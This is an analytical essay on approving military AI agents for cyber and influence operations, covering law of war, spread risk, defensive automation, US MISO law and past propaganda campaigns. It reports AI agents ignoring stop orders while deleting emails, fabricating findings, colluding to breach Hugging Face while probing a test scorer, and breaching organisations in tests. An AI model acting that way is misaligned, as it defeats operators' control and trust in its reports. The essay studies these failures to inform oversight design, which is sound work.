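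The most detailed recent public text on approving individual operations concerns law enforcement. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, lets vetted companies act against foreign criminal groups under government control. Two programme directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing beforehand. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anybody, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum does not bind military commanders, but requiring written approval for each operation and forbidding a short list of outcomes would suit many military operations too.

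### The target, its owner and the law of war

The approving authority can't tell from a network address who owns a machine or who depends on it. The enemy's supply database might run on a rented server in a neutral country, next to a pharmacy chain's ordering system. American officials faced a version of this problem in 2016, when Cyber Command planned to remove Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that agencies had argued over whether to warn the host governments, some of them allies.

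It can also be unclear whether a target belongs to a state. Under the August memorandum, officials are to assume that a foreign hacking group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This speeds up action against criminals, but some groups work for a state without leaving clear evidence of it, so an approving authority who adopted the same rule could strike a foreign government's agency by mistake.

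Most offensive cyber operations probably take place outside armed conflict, as the Dutch officers Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers point out in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025). The peacetime rules on force and coercion apply to those operations. During an armed conflict, the approving authority must also ask whether the operation is an "attack", because the strictest rules for protecting civilians apply only to attacks.

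Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers treat an operation as violent if it is expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Code that makes a turbine tear itself apart is therefore an attack, but copying files is not. States and experts disagree about operations that stop a system from working without breaking it. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual counted loss of function as damage only if repair would require replacing physical parts. France's position, published in 2019, is broader and includes operations that temporarily stop a system from providing its service. Israel said in 2020 that an attack requires expected physical damage, injury or death. Locking clerks out of their computers for a night would probably be an attack in the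 French view but not in the Israeli one.

Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies, State A and State B, that release the same self-directing malware against a common enemy. Military systems fail, and the effects spread to civilian systems with severe consequences. State A considers this an attack and applies the full rules on attacks, while State B considers it an ordinary military operation and does not, although it must still take constant care to spare civilians. The Lieber Institute article warns that states may design operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack. An approving authority can avoid most of the dispute by applying the attack rules to any operation likely to disable something that civilians use. The drawback is that staff will sometimes do a full legal review of a minor disruption.

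Three duties apply if the operation is an attack. The first, distinction, means aiming only at military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The supply database easily qualifies. The server it runs on may qualify too, even though pharmacies share it. Their use of it then counts in the next assessment.

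Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A patient's death for lack of medicine clearly counts as harm. Lawyers generally don't count mere inconvenience, and they disagree about whether to count long losses of service that damage nothing.

The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties. Suspension is the hardest of these for an AI agent, because nobody can suspend an agent that has lost contact with its operators. Pouw and Pijpers add that people usually stay in the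 loop during planning but their oversight weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring, which is when a mistaken assumption about the pharmacies would be discovered.

### Effect and spillover

Staff should state the expected effect in terms they can check afterwards, such as "no fuel requests leave the depot before 06:00". Even then, it can be hard to tell what caused the effect. After the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, President Trump attributed power cuts to a cyberattack. Otto recalls that experts told CyberScoop cyber operations might have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the outages. If a commander can't tell whether the code caused an effect, the next estimate of what similar code will do is based on a guess.

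The best-known case of uncontrolled spread is NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware. Russian military hackers released it on 27 June 2017 through an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. It spread by itself through connected networks and reached other countries within hours. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT Express, and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. The program also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company.

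NotPetya was not an AI system, and it is unclear whether its makers wanted the damage abroad or didn't care about it. Their entry point exposed anyone who used a common product. A limit that permits action against every router of a certain make would create a similar risk. Recovery depended partly on luck. Maersk found an intact copy of records it needed to rebuild its network on a machine in a Ghana office, which was offline because of a power cut when the program spread.

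A simple calculation shows how sensitive the damage is to the rate of spread. Suppose each affected system leads on average to r further unintended ones. The first machine leads to r others, those lead to r² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first machine, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1

The total is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or above, the formula gives no finite total, and only a shortage of vulnerable machines or human intervention limits the damage.

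When r is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the expected total. If staff estimate r at 0.9 and the true value is 0.95, they will expect 10 affected machines when they should expect 20. The actual total can also be far above the average. If the number of onward effects from each machine varies at random, following a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation at r = 0.9 is 30 machines, three times the average. An authority asked to approve "about ten" should therefore ask how many machines would be affected in the worst case in a hundred.

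The model treats r as constant, but in a real network it may jump when the code reaches a well-connected server. If the agent can find new routes, r is also harder to estimate from a rehearsal. An agent confined to named machines cannot spread to others, provided the limit holds, but other systems that depend on those machines may still fail. The pharmacies could lose their ordering system even if the agent never touched it.

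Code can also spread without doing much harm. Stuxnet reached many thousands of computers outside the Natanz plant, but its destructive part acted only on equipment that matched the plant's, so the harm elsewhere was mostly the work of removing it. A reviewer needs to estimate the spread of the code separately from the spread of its effects.

### Lost intelligence and the adversary's response

An operation that disrupts a network usually reveals that someone had access to it. If an intelligence agency has been reading the supply database for months to learn where the enemy is moving fuel, locking the enemy out for one night could end that source. The field commander would benefit from the delay while the agency lost the intelligence, so someone responsible for both should decide. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have long shared a chief, which puts both interests before the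 same officer. An AI agent searching for a route may also expose other accesses that nobody meant to use that night, so the approval should list which accesses it is allowed to put at risk.

The adversary's response depends on what it thinks is happening. Defenders who find an agent in a supply network can't easily tell whether it was placed there to read the records, lock them for a night or prepare something worse. This uncertainty may matter little during open war, but in a crisis they may prepare for the worst, particularly if the same network carries messages for air defence or nuclear forces. Sutton says cyber operations give leaders options "below the level of armed conflict" before they turn to physical force. The argument is reasonable if both sides agree on where that level is, but the French and Israeli positions on attacks show that even friendly governments draw a related legal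 line differently.

### Limits, supervision and halting

Staff can settle some of these judgments before launch, while others depend on what the agent finds.

| Judgment | What people can settle beforehand | What may depend on conditions inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | The order, the authority behind it and its expiry time | Whether the network really belongs to the adversary |
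| Target and owner | Lists of permitted and forbidden machines | Whether a listed machine has moved or gained civilian users |
| Effect | Permitted actions, their duration and a tested way to reverse them | Whether the real system behaves like the rehearsal copy |
| Proportionality | The military advantage and the most civilian harm it could justify | Which civilian services depend on the machine that night |
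| Spread | A ban on acting beyond the listed machines | Connections that nobody mapped |
| Intelligence loss | Which accesses the agent may put at risk | Whether defenders have noticed it |
| Adversary's response | Networks to avoid, and whom to warn | Signs that the network also serves nuclear or air-defence forces |

For each entry in the right-hand column, the approving authority can tell the agent to ask a person, to stop, or to follow a rule written in advance. Stopping should usually be the default when contact may fail. In the database operation, stopping needlessly loses one night's advantage, but continuing wrongly may harm patients. The balance would be different for an operation protecting troops already under fire.

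*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) offers auditors a useful measure called "goal-specification granularity", which is how much of the operative decision-making a person fixes when configuring and launching the system. It ranges from a hacker approving each step that an agent proposes to a hacker setting a broad goal and leaving the system to make the decisions that cause the harm. The paper is about whether civilian hackers lose their protection from attack, a question that does not arise in the same way for soldiers, but its finding on records matters for auditing any operation. Existing technical instruments for governing AI do not log or report this property, so two operations can both be recorded as "approved by commander" even if one commander chose the machines and the other chose only the goal.

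A supplier's description of its product is a poor substitute for such a record. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, distinguishes automated tools, which carry out predefined tasks, from autonomous ones, which adapt to situations their designers did not foresee. He warns that buyers who believe a tool is autonomous may reduce oversight just when they need it. His main example is XBOW, which looks for software flaws. Its maker said it needed "no human input", yet the company's security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches develops a rival tool, and his view that full autonomy was only an aspiration dates from 2025. The advice to find out who checks the output still holds.

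Supervision also needs a rule for when an operation exceeds its limits. The August memorandum requires a company that discovers such a breach to stop the operation, carry out procedures to minimise the intrusion and notify the government immediately. With an AI agent, discovery is the weak point, because these duties begin only once somebody notices the breach.

Even then, the agent may not obey. Saito and colleagues describe an incident in February 2026 in which a user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting on them. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and it began deleting emails. It continued despite repeated orders to stop, until the user physically shut the process down. An operator can't physically shut down an agent inside an enemy's network. The limits and the expiry time should therefore be kept in separate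 software, where the agent can't forget or change them, and before launch staff should test the stop command with the connection lost.

### What recent AI agents have done

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. They decided, for example, whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and which data to take.

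Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, in some cases reporting login details that did not work. For a spy this mostly wastes time, because the false login fails. The same fault would be more dangerous in the database operation if the agent falsely reported that a server belonged to the enemy army. It could then disable the wrong machine and report the operation as a success.

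The campaign is good evidence that an AI system can do much of an intrusion against real defenders, but weak evidence about how many human decisions a lawful military operation needs. Four to six decisions were enough for operators who wanted to steal data and had little reason to care about proportionality. The figures come from the company that supplied the model. That company could see its own logs but not everything the operators did elsewhere. Campaigns that nobody detected may have gone differently.

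In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Somebody who had approved 1,200 separate agents, each with its own limits, would not have approved a group that shared information and carried out an attack together.

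The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This was a company's test, so Section 395 did not apply, but a military unit that took nine days to recognise its own operation could not have met the section's 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress.

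At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Here the people who set up the tests had made the mistake. An approving authority should therefore check the boundary the system enforces as well as the one in the written order.

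The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that it had found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, so about 8 per cent of runs were affected. If every run carried that same risk independently, a unit that made 20 runs would have about an 82 per cent chance of at least one unsanctioned action. Military use would involve a different model, instructions and safeguards, so there is no reason to expect exactly this rate there.

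Tests like these can show that a kind of failure is possible, and testers can repeat them to see whether a fix works, but they cannot show how often an enemy will provoke the failure or how officers will behave when a battle depends on the result. Military units may do better than the test runs because they rehearse against a known target and take legal advice, or worse because their targets set traps and their networks are harder to observe.

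### Defending one's own network

The argument for letting software act without human approval is strongest when a force defends its own network. The force owns the machines, can map what depends on them and can practise restoring them. If the software malfunctions, staff can unplug the machine it runs on. The force also has to respond at the intruder's speed. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, says that AI agents cut work that once took months or years to "minutes and seconds", according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. Hensley is arguing for faster defences, so he may have chosen the most alarming comparison.

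The US Army is moving towards automatic defence in stages. Its cyber command began building AI agents for a few roles in April 2026 and has since mapped out a full protection team of agents. Their work includes attacking networks as well as running and defending them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that all of this work still had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command plans to give agents more freedom as they prove reliable. A separate programme, Project Griffin, is meant to respond to threats without needing an operator to intervene immediately.

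The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that, according to Eubank, none of the agents had yet strayed. How reassuring that is depends on how many decisions they have made. A statistical rule of thumb is that, after a run of trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 decisions without an error, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, which an intelligent attacker will try to prevent.

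False alarms are a more ordinary danger. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that its monitoring platform detects malicious activity at roughly a 90 per cent success rate. The figure doesn't measure how often the platform flags harmless activity. Suppose 10 of 100,000 connections in a day are malicious, and the platform catches 9 of them but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 100 of its 109 alarms would be false. A person might quickly dismiss most of the false ones. A system that automatically cut off every flagged machine would disconnect about 11 healthy machines, possibly including some that handle ammunition orders, for each real intruder.

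A defensive tool can also cause damage with no enemy involved. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The software had trusted access to those machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. An AI defender with similar access could repeat one wrong decision across a force just as quickly. An approving authority can limit the damage by capping how many machines the system may isolate in an hour without a person's approval. However, the cap will help an intruder who infects machines faster than that.

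The agents also give attackers a new target. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, Lawrence (2026) reports an Army official's warning that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would leave it more exposed. An intruder who took over a defensive agent would gain its permission to disconnect machines. The official wanted industry's help in preventing this, so the Army evidently did not regard the problem as solved.

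Finally, "one's own network" can be hard to define. Armies rent commercial cloud services, connect to allies' networks and depend on contractors' computers. Cutting off an infected contractor may protect a headquarters but also stop repairs to an ally's aircraft. If the defensive system reaches into the contractor's computers, or follows the intruder back to a foreign server, the commander can no longer rely on owning the affected systems or having tested how to restore them. That step needs separate approval, and it may legally count as an attack even though its purpose is defensive.

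## Approving an information operation

Suppose a commander wants to discourage young men in a neighbouring country from joining an armed group that recruits them with false promises of pay. Over a month, an AI system would write and post 5,000 short messages in three local languages. The messages would change what people believe, and staff couldn't reverse that at a set time, as they could unlock a supply database. The approving authority has to decide who the audience is, whether the messages are true, whether they name their sender and what harm could follow if people believe them. It must also decide whether the messages will reach the public at home, who else in government must agree, and when the operation ends.

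### From the audience to the end date

The plan should define the audience narrowly enough for a reviewer to tell who is outside it, for example "unemployed men aged 18 to 25 in two border districts" rather than "the border population". A narrow definition also helps staff decide whom to consult about how a message will sound, since a joke about a local elder might work in one district and start a feud in the next. Other people will still read the posts, so the plan should name the most likely unintended readers, such as the recruits' parents and the group's commanders.

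A message can be accurate and still mislead. For example, it may truthfully say that a group paid its recruits nothing in March but omit that the group paid them double in April. If staff attach evidence for each factual claim, a reviewer can check the claim and notice when it is out of date. An AI system that rewrites the claim in 500 ways may omit "March" from some versions, so checking only the original is not enough.

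The messages may name the military as their sender, leave the sender out, or pretend to come from a local person. Recruits who know that a foreign army is addressing them may distrust it, but they can allow for its motives. The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare* reports that Pentagon policy discourages spreading false information, but that no American law forbids fictitious accounts. The reviewer should judge the sender and the message separately, because an invented mother could post only accurate pay figures. Anyone who approves a hidden sender should assume that somebody will eventually expose it and that the exposure will damage the state's standing.

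To judge harm, the reviewer has to imagine what a person who believed the message would do next. A recruit might desert and be shot for it. The group might punish a family for having the message on a phone. An accurate message about unpaid wages could get a deserter killed as easily as a false one. Messages about medicine, food and safe roads need the most care, because people act on them immediately and at physical risk to themselves.

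Some of the young men will have cousins in the commander's country who read the same language and share the posts. Staff should estimate how many readers will be in the commander's country, and if the AI system chooses where to post, its limits should exclude places where those readers gather.

Other parts of government may know things the commander doesn't. The embassy may have heard that the group's leader is about to open peace talks, and an intelligence agency may have an informant among the recruits. Consulting them is of little use unless they can delay the operation or take the dispute to somebody senior.

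An end date stops new messages, but the old ones stay online unless staff remove them. The plan should specify what happens to the accounts and who answers people who write back. It also needs a condition for stopping early, because a system that adjusts its messages to whatever draws replies may drift from an approved topic, such as unpaid wages, to insults about the group's religion.

### American approval law

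Section 1631 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2020 is the main public statement of the Pentagon's authority. The section, printed in a note to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, affirms that the secretary of defense may conduct military operations in the "information environment", including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. These operations may take place outside areas of active hostilities and may have influence as their purpose. In *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2019), the legal scholar Robert Chesney noted that Congress had not specified what kind or degree of threat to American "interests" would justify an operation, and he called the invitation "quite broad". The recruitment campaign would easily fall within this authority.

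Congress classed clandestine information operations, like secret cyber operations, as a traditional military activity, which exempts them from the covert action rules. Chesney explains that "clandestine" normally describes an operation that nobody is supposed to detect, while "covert" describes one whose sponsor can deny its role. Section 1631 uses "clandestine" but defines it to include deniable operations too. The definition covers operations that the president or the secretary has authorised, but it doesn't require either of them to read each message or plan.

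Public joint doctrine has long described three levels of approval for MISO, the US military's messaging to foreign audiences. The secretary or the president approves a programme that sets the objectives, themes and broad audiences. A combatant commander, who leads US forces in a region or for a function such as special operations, approves plans under that programme. The commander or a delegate then approves the messages, usually in a series aimed at one audience for one purpose. People write their messages before this last approval, but an AI system that composes replies as it goes writes them afterwards, so the approver has agreed only to a description of the messages.

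Section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after forces execute a new MISO plan approved by a combatant commander, or change the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the objectives, audience, methods, personnel, cost, expected duration and desired outcome. Chesney had criticised the 2019 legislation for providing only quarterly briefings, and Congress added the 48-hour rule in December 2022. The section does not define a change in scope. A commander who replaced twenty writers with a set of AI agents, but kept the same audience and objective, could argue that only the method had changed. Since the notice must describe methods, the safer reading is that the secretary should notify Congress of such a change.

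Two provisions protect the American public. Section 2241a of Title 10, reproduced in FindLaw's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, forbids the department to fund publicity or propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it. Section 398(c) forbids the department to fund clandestine MISO designed to influence American political processes, policies, opinions, or the media that American organisations produce for Americans.

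The second test is about design, so an operation does not become unlawful because a relative in Minnesota reads a post meant for a border district. But a commander who expects half the readers to be in the United States will find it hard to argue that the operation was designed only for a foreign audience. To limit such leakage, Congress made the secretary's principal information operations adviser responsible for a "rigorous risk management process". The adviser also sets standards for whether the department publicly acknowledges an operation.

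### Limits in international law

The International Court of Justice applied the rule against intervention in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The rule forbids coercion, and most of the Tallinn Manual's experts think propaganda doesn't count as coercion. Telling young men that an armed group won't pay them is probably far from coercive. A false announcement that their government had postponed an election would be much closer to coercion.

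Other limits apply whether or not a message is coercive. States may not incite genocide, and in an armed conflict Additional Protocol I forbids threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. In the Nicaragua case, the court also found that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by giving rebels a manual on psychological operations, so a state can break the law through a text alone. An AI system that writes in three languages therefore needs its ban on encouraging unlawful violence tested in all three, including slang.

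### The accounts exposed in 2022

Two American campaigns run by people are the best public evidence of how such approvals fail. In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed overlapping networks of accounts and gave the data to Graphika, a company that studies social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Their report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes a series of covert campaigns that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia over almost five years. Twitter named the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta named the United States. The researchers did not attribute the covert accounts to a particular organisation.

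The operators used invented people with computer-generated faces, and ten of the Central Asian accounts and pages posed as news outlets. The operators' routine was easy to spot because several groups of accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, and two groups did so at intervals of roughly 15 or 30 minutes.

Few people responded. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data disclosed their connection to the US military. Two of the sham outlets produced videos that drew hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, but one of these videos was a non-political item about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. Likes are a poor measure of belief, particularly where people fear showing approval. Even so, anyone who asked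 for these figures every quarter would have had good reason to close most of the accounts years earlier.

In September 2022 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, ordered the commands that run online psychological operations to account for their activities by the following month. Officials in the White House, the State Department and parts of the Pentagon had objected to the methods, The Hill reported, citing the Washington Post.

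### The anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines

The more serious failure became public two years later, when Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) found that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines from spring 2020 to mid-2021. At least 300 Twitter accounts matched former officials' descriptions of the Philippine operation. The accounts posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". One post said that Chinese protective equipment and vaccines were fake but the coronavirus was real.

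The campaign began as a response to China. Its officials had suggested without evidence that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and American commanders feared that its medical aid would draw Southeast Asian governments towards Beijing. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors in Washington to fight back. He turned to psychological operations soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida.

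At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, arguing in video calls with the Pentagon that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. The military had previously needed embassy approval for psychological operations in a country at peace, so their objections might once have ended the matter. But in 2019 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, had signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat and let commanders bypass the State Department. Braga pushed for the campaign, and the Pentagon used the authority in Esper's order to override the diplomats. Reuters did not identify any one official who gave the final approval.

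US Central Command, responsible for the Middle East and Central Asia, then started its own version. Its accounts played on the fear that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which would matter to many Muslims. The manufacturer Sinovac said its vaccine contained none, and many Islamic authorities held that vaccines with pork gelatin would be permissible anyway because they saved lives. Twitter traced more than 150 fake accounts to Central Command and its contractors in an internal investigation.

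Facebook executives warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that their staff could easily identify the accounts and that the posts broke company rules. The Pentagon promised to stop its COVID propaganda but didn't. After President Biden took office, the company went to the National Security Council, which ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021. Some posts continued through April, and other deceptive messages about COVID continued into the summer.

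Nobody knows how many people the campaign dissuaded from getting vaccinated. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a controversy over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016, and Reuters could not determine how widely people had seen the American posts. The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024) reports that the Philippine health department sought an investigation.

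This case is strong evidence against the idea that a person's approval makes an operation safe. The people who ran it had time, authority and an explicit warning. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," a senior officer involved told Reuters. They had asked whether the messages would hurt China, but not what a Filipino who believed them would do. The 2019 order had also removed the officials most likely to insist on that second question.

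A defender of human control could point out that people eventually stopped the campaign, and that an AI system told to discredit a vaccine would have had no embassy to complain to it. But it took those people about a year, and they were outside the chain of command that ran the campaign, so a second signature from the same headquarters would probably have made no difference.

A Pentagon review that began in late 2021 found the campaign, along with other messages that a senior official described as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The official told Reuters that the department had since rescinded parts of Esper's order. The revised policy required commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned and restricted messages aimed at broad populations.

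The audit also criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from, and military leaders for failing to control their contractors. Poor concealment was a strange thing to criticise, because the operation's main fault was its content, and better-hidden accounts would have done the same harm for longer. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

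### The Special Operations Command document

A year after the Reuters investigation, a procurement document showed that US Special Operations Command wanted AI to do more of this work. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025), published by The Intercept in August, describes a list of technologies that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. For its MISO work, it sought AI agents, or several language models in specialised roles, to "increase the scale of influence operations". The command said it wanted them because the online environment moves too fast for military personnel to engage an audience adequately. It also wanted to "influence audiences in real time" and "suppress dissenting arguments".

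Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told The Intercept that the command's online MISO did not target the American public and that the Pentagon's responsible-AI framework ensures accountability "by requiring human oversight and decision-making". His answer leaves open which decisions people make. If the system exists because people cannot keep up with the conversation, they can hardly approve each reply. Lessard's statement is easiest to reconcile with the document if the command means that a human is on the loop, or that people set limits in advance.

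There is little public evidence that the command has bought or fielded such a system. In October 2026 it made an agreement with Smack Technologies for an AI prototype to support joint military campaigning, according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). Campaigning can include influence work, but the announcement is not evidence that the prototype writes messages. Public contracts are also weak evidence about clandestine programmes, which few officials know about.

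American forces have practised using AI in information operations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns*, published by CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, describes the Cyber Fortress exercise in Virginia, where two teams competed to influence opinion on a simulated internet. The attacking team used AI to write messages in several languages, imitate ordinary commenters and change its themes when a message failed. The defending team used it to draft rebuttals, with human analysts supplying context and judgment. The article gives no measurements of either team's performance, and because the population was simulated, a bad message could not harm anyone.

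### Persuasion in studies and in the field

Commanders will ask whether messages written by AI persuade anyone. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 8,221 Americans. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write articles making the same points as articles from real covert propaganda campaigns. About 24 per cent of people who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with about 47 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read the GPT-3 versions. When a person edited the prompts or discarded weak drafts, the gap between GPT-3 and the originals narrowed or disappeared. These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 is several generations old.

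In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign by comparing a website's output before and after it began using AI to produce its articles in September 2023. The site, which had ties to Russia, more than doubled its production and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers measured the change in output in the field, but they tested persuasion on readers they had recruited and given the articles to read.

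In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a changed answer on a questionnaire, because it costs the giver money.

None of these results predicts how 5,000 posts will affect people in a border district. Study participants agreed to read or talk, but a young man scrolling through his phone can ignore a message, mistake it for an advertisement or never see it. At the 2022 average, 5,000 posts would collect about 2,450 likes in total. The posts in that case were clumsy, and a system that holds a private conversation in fluent dialect might be far more persuasive, especially with somebody who is lonely or frightened.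 That possibility strengthens the case for control, because a more persuasive message also does more harm when it is wrong, for example about which road is safe.

To find out whether the operation worked, staff would need to compare recruitment in districts that received the messages with recruitment in similar districts that didn't. The people running the campaign are poorly placed to make this comparison fairly. Section 1631 required the secretary to designate a body to measure the effects of information operations, and that body must be organisationally independent of the units conducting them. An approving authority can require the body's assessment before renewing a plan.

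### Control over removing hostile content

A force may also use AI defensively, to find an adversary's messages and get them taken down. This affects the defender's own citizens, even though it looks safer than writing propaganda. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who work for Dutch and Australian defence research bodies, studied this defensive use in two workshops in Adelaide in May 2024. Ten experts in fields from engineering to ethics took part. In the first workshop, they listed what an attacker and a defender each need to do, and the researchers arranged their suggestions into two diagrams. The second workshop was an ethical analysis.

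The workshops drew on a real case. After a man stabbed shoppers in Sydney in April 2024, social media accounts falsely named a student, Ben Cohen, as the attacker, and he faced abuse for about 14 hours. Several of the accounts that spread the claim were antisemitic or pro-Kremlin.

| Risk | Function | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Attacker creates content using psychological techniques | Manipulation of vulnerable people; no distinction between combatants and civilians |
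| High | Defender detects hostile content, removes it, or bans and punishes its authors | Mistakes that fall hardest on vulnerable groups and restrict speech |
| High | Defender deters the enemy, including by counterattack | Possible breach of the principles of the law of war |
| Medium | Defender slows the spread of content, offers another account or rewards good behaviour | Bias in deciding whom to favour |
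| Medium | Defender educates users, gathers counterintelligence or regulates platforms | Manipulation, loss of privacy or excessive official power |

The ranking is the researchers' own first appraisal, and the workshop did not vote on it. The researchers give a manipulative message sent to deter an enemy a lower rating than the same message sent by the enemy, on the ground that the first is part of a counteroffensive. This is hard to defend, because the message manipulates the civilian who reads it in both cases. An approving authority would do better to rate its own messages as it would rate the adversary's. In the recruitment campaign, the invented mother would then count against the plan, because she hides the sender's intent.

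Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to keep control even over removing hostile content. Current systems judge context badly, and an error repeated at scale could silence a minority group. If software wrongly removes a whistleblower's post, it may be unclear who is accountable. Users may also resent a machine's censorship enough to believe the removed claim more firmly. In the Sydney case, Ben Cohen was mentioned about 72,000 times, many of them by people trying to correct the lie. A filter that ignored context and removed every post linking him to the attack would also have removed the posts defending him.

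Waiting for a person's decision also has a drawback, since each of those 14 hours harmed him. The paper's preference for milder measures could allow earlier action. Software could slow the spread of a suspicious claim within pre-authorised limits while a person decides whether to remove it, and staff could lift the restriction if the software was wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that the people in control need the trust of the community whose posts they judge, which would often rule out a military officer.

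### Approving messages by sample

The recruitment campaign has 5,000 messages. If staff need two minutes for each, reading them all takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week for four people. That is feasible when the system writes all the messages in advance. A commander in a hurry might instead approve all 5,000 if staff find no faults in a random sample of 300.

The rule of thumb for the Army's defensive agents, 3 divided by the number of trials, applies to messages too. If 1 per cent of the messages were faulty, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. So if the sample is clean, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the batch contains no more than about 50 faulty messages. This assumes reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they miss one in five, their 300 readings count as only 240, and the limit rises to about 62 messages.

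Whether 50 faulty messages are tolerable depends on the fault. Fifty spelling mistakes would be embarrassing, but a single message that sends deserters down a mined road could kill them. A random sample of 300 has only a 6 per cent chance of including that message. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, staff would have to read 4,750 of the 5,000 messages, which is almost as much work as reading them all.

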